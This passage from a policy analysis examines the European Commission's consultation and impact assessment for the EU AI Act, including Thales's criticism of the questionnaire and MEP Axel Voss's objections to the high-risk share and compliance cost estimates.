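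These comments show that officials were confident enough of the outline to present it to outsiders three weeks before the Board criticised the draft for lacking a complete set of options. Because the comments came five months after the consultation closed, they do not show that the Commission had decided before it began. The White Paper is better evidence of that, because its February proposals closely match the outline in the comments.

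Among other changes after the consultation, the Commission dropped the sector criterion and the voluntary label. Both had considerable support, so neither change is good evidence that the percentages influenced the Commission's decisions. The high-risk uses that respondents named in free text probably had more influence. The main structure of the law stayed close to what the Commission had proposed in the White Paper. This is normal for a white paper, which exists to test a proposal, but it limits what the word "supported" can mean.

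### Criticism of the consultation

While the consultation was still open, the French aerospace company Thales criticised the questionnaire in its reply. Tallberg and colleagues quote the company as writing that the emphasis seemed to be "more on concerns than on opportunities". Thales wanted the Commission to highlight examples of AI's benefits. The objection is partly fair because, although the first part of the questionnaire was about promoting AI, the question on concerns listed only possible harms. High scores on that question show that respondents took the harms seriously, but not whether they thought the benefits were greater. The Commission does not appear to have published a reply to Thales.

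Civil society organisations mostly criticised the substance of the planned law. The January 2021 open letter, for example, demanded prohibitions and did not dispute the consultation figures. PICUM, a network for undocumented migrants' rights, had argued in its reply that a trusted external body should check compliance. The Commission instead let providers check their own compliance for most high-risk systems not covered by existing product law.

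Civil society, industry and members of the European Parliament appear not to have published any criticism of the percentages in the stakeholder boxes or the bases used to calculate them. The closest thing to such criticism is the Board's request for more balance, which was about a draft.

### Criticism of the cost estimates

The cost estimates attracted more criticism. In 2022 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked in his *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* for the Parliament's staff to produce a substitute impact assessment. He did not mention the consultation. His first objection was to the assumption that about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. He argued that the sectors affected could account for up to 35% of the European economy, and that the consultants themselves had written that the true proportion of high-risk AI was unknown.

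The uncertainty is real, but the 35% measures something different, the economic output of whole sectors. Many AI systems in a sector such as education or employment would not be high-risk.

Voss also considered the Commission's estimate of compliance costs too low. It used an hourly wage of €32, which industry had already called too low at workshops in 2020. He estimated that setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for keeping products compliant) would cost at least €400,000. For an average small or medium-sized firm with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, €400,000 would be 40% of one year's profit. He also said the Commission had ignored indirect costs, such as firms deciding not to invest in AI at all.

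The Board rejected a draft impact assessment for three reasons, and on costs it said that the draft was unclear. Voss therefore overstated the Board's position when he wrote that it had initially rejected the AI Act because it predicted high compliance costs. His point about quality management is stronger, because the cost table that the European Commission attached to the Board's second opinion includes €1,000 to €2,000 a day for auditing a quality management system but has no entry for setting one up.

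The Commission responded to the Board's remaining concerns before it published the assessment. It expanded the annex on costs, explained where its figures differed from the consultants', and added a section on how lower fees and other support would help small firms. It does not appear to have published a reply to Voss.
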